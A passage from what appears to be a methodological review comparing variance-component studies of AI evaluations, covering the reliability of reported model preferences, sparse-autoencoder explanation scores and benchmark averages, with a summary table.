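| Instruments × outcomes | 29.7% |
| Models × outcomes | 2.7% |
| Models × instruments × outcomes | 18.6% |
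| Repetitions | 31.1% |

Hung's object of measurement is the difference between models' preferences, which accounts for 2.7% of the variance. The last two rows count as error, so the coefficient for one instrument and one repetition is 2.7/(2.7 + 18.6 + 31.1), or 0.051. Unlimited repetitions with the same instrument would raise it only to 0.12. All five instruments with five repetitions give 0.348, and reaching 0.8 would take about 38 instruments.

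The coefficients change if a researcher only wants to know how one model ranks the outcomes. Preferences that all the models share then count as signal too, and the interaction between instruments and outcomes counts as error. The same variance components give a coefficient of 0.21 for one instrument and one repetition, and 0.65 for the full design. The 0.21 is still poor, but the 0.051 applies only to differences between models, not to all the preferences a model reports.

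Those differences may be small partly because the three excluded models (Claude, Llama and Hermes) mostly agreed less with the others. The average profiles of the five remaining models correlate at 0.62 to 0.95. Claude was excluded because it answered exactly zero to every exchange-rate question. Gemini did so 96% of the time but stayed in the analysis, where standardizing gives its few nonzero answers as much spread as a full set of preferences. The general conclusion doesn't depend on Gemini. The three-way interaction makes up 87.6% of the variance specific to models (18.6 out of 21.3), and this share stayed between 78% and 93% when any one model or instrument was left out. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the share averaged 28%.

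Some preferences were much more stable. For human oversight, the coefficient with five instruments and five repetitions was 0.894. For weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and keeping memories, the estimated model component was negative, so Hung set it to zero.

### Scores for explanations of a model's internals

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found a similar problem in research on how language models work. A *sparse autoencoder* splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable concept. One language model looks at text that activates a feature and writes an explanation, and another scores how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity. Researchers use these scores to compare autoencoder designs.

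Van der Ben and colleagues varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes explanations of the autoencoder's features, and the wording of those explanations. They estimated the variance components by REML for four kinds of score and two language models. In every case, these choices together contributed more variance than the autoencoder's design. For a score based on simulating a feature's activity in Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. For a score based on detecting texts that activate a feature in Apertus-8B, the collection of texts accounted for 50% and the design for 11%. They call these estimates approximate because the experiment crossed the factors only partially.

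With features as the object of measurement, the simulation score had near-zero reliability across random draws. The features that scored highest in one draw were hardly more likely than others to score highest in the next, which is a serious problem for anyone who selects particular features to study or manipulate.

The 59% is a smaller problem for comparing designs than it appears. Average scores stayed fairly stable between draws, which suggests that a draw raises some features' scores and lowers others. Averaging over 250 features would divide this variance by 250, leaving it well below the variance between designs. The choice of text collection is a bigger problem for these comparisons, because the average simulation score for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections.

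### Comparing the studies

Two other studies analyzed benchmark averages. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Bayesian model to the results of seven language models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. Differences between language models accounted for 66.7% of the variance on tests of knowledge and understanding, but on reasoning tests the largest component was the interaction between benchmarks and language models, at 46.3%. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. The contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variance, more than the model's architecture did. Few contributors submitted models of every type, so the variance estimates for complicated interactions are unreliable.

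| Study | Estimator | Object of measurement | Variance divided | Main shares | Where interactions and noise go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, MT-Bench | ANOVA | One model's average | One score, or the average | Judges 18–29%, or 95–97% | Interactions with judges in the residual |
| Messing, AILuminate | REML | Average safety rating | The average | Judges 43.8%, items 20.8% | Two-way interactions separate |
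| Messing, MMLU | REML | Average accuracy | The average | Items 72.2%, prompts 2.7% | Two-way interactions separate |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | REML | Not specified | One response | Models 40.9%, prompts 36.4% | Models × prompts separate; one item only |
| Romanou and colleagues | Variance within and between items | One model's accuracy | One score | Prompts about half, or over a quarter | Interaction and run noise counted as prompts |
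| Wang | Moments | Difference between two models | One paired difference | Runs usually exceed items | Items × models counted as items |
| Hung | ANOVA | Differences between models' preferences | One standardized score | Instruments × outcomes 29.7%, models × outcomes 2.7% | All separate |
| van der Ben and colleagues, simulation | REML | Features, or autoencoder designs | One feature's score | Draws 59%, design under 7% | Only partly separable |
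| Uppadhyay and colleagues, reasoning | Bayesian | Languages | One benchmark average | Benchmarks × models 46.3% | Main interactions separate |
| Hardy and colleagues | Mixed model | Submitted models | One benchmark average | Contributors about 9% | Highest interaction in the residual |

Readers cannot use the column of main shares to rank sources of variation. The choice of estimator explains little of the disagreement, since ANOVA and REML usually agree on balanced data. The shares depend far more on which variance is in the denominator, as the first row shows, and on the universe of conditions. Messing's prompts had to keep the same task and answer format, whereas Haase and colleagues deliberately included prompts meant to change the output. The range of models has a similar effect. Uppadhyay and colleagues compared models with 3.5 to 122 billion parameters, and a set of equally strong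 models would have produced a smaller model component.

Conversion is possible only if a study publishes its variance components and the number of levels of each factor. Even then, a residual that contains an interaction can't be converted reliably, because more runs shrink only the noise part of it.

Some patterns recur despite these differences. Whenever language models do the scoring, the choice of judge strongly affects average scores, and adding items doesn't correct for a judge's strictness. This is consistent with the ceiling that *Ask Which, Not How Good* found for rankings by a single judge. Interactions between judges and responses, instruments and outcomes, or benchmarks and models are often at least as large as the main effects. The fact that a prompt or judge works well for one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work well for another.

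How much prompts and runs matter depends much more on the task. Mild changes in prompt wording had little effect on multiple-choice accuracy, but prompts had a large effect on the originality of ideas. In the same set of responses, runs contributed a third of the variance in the number of ideas and a tenth of the variance in their originality. For a new evaluation, Messing recommends running a small pilot with the actual prompts and judges instead of relying on percentages from other studies. In one of his tests, a pilot an eighth the size of the full experiment led to the same broad advice about how to divide the budget.
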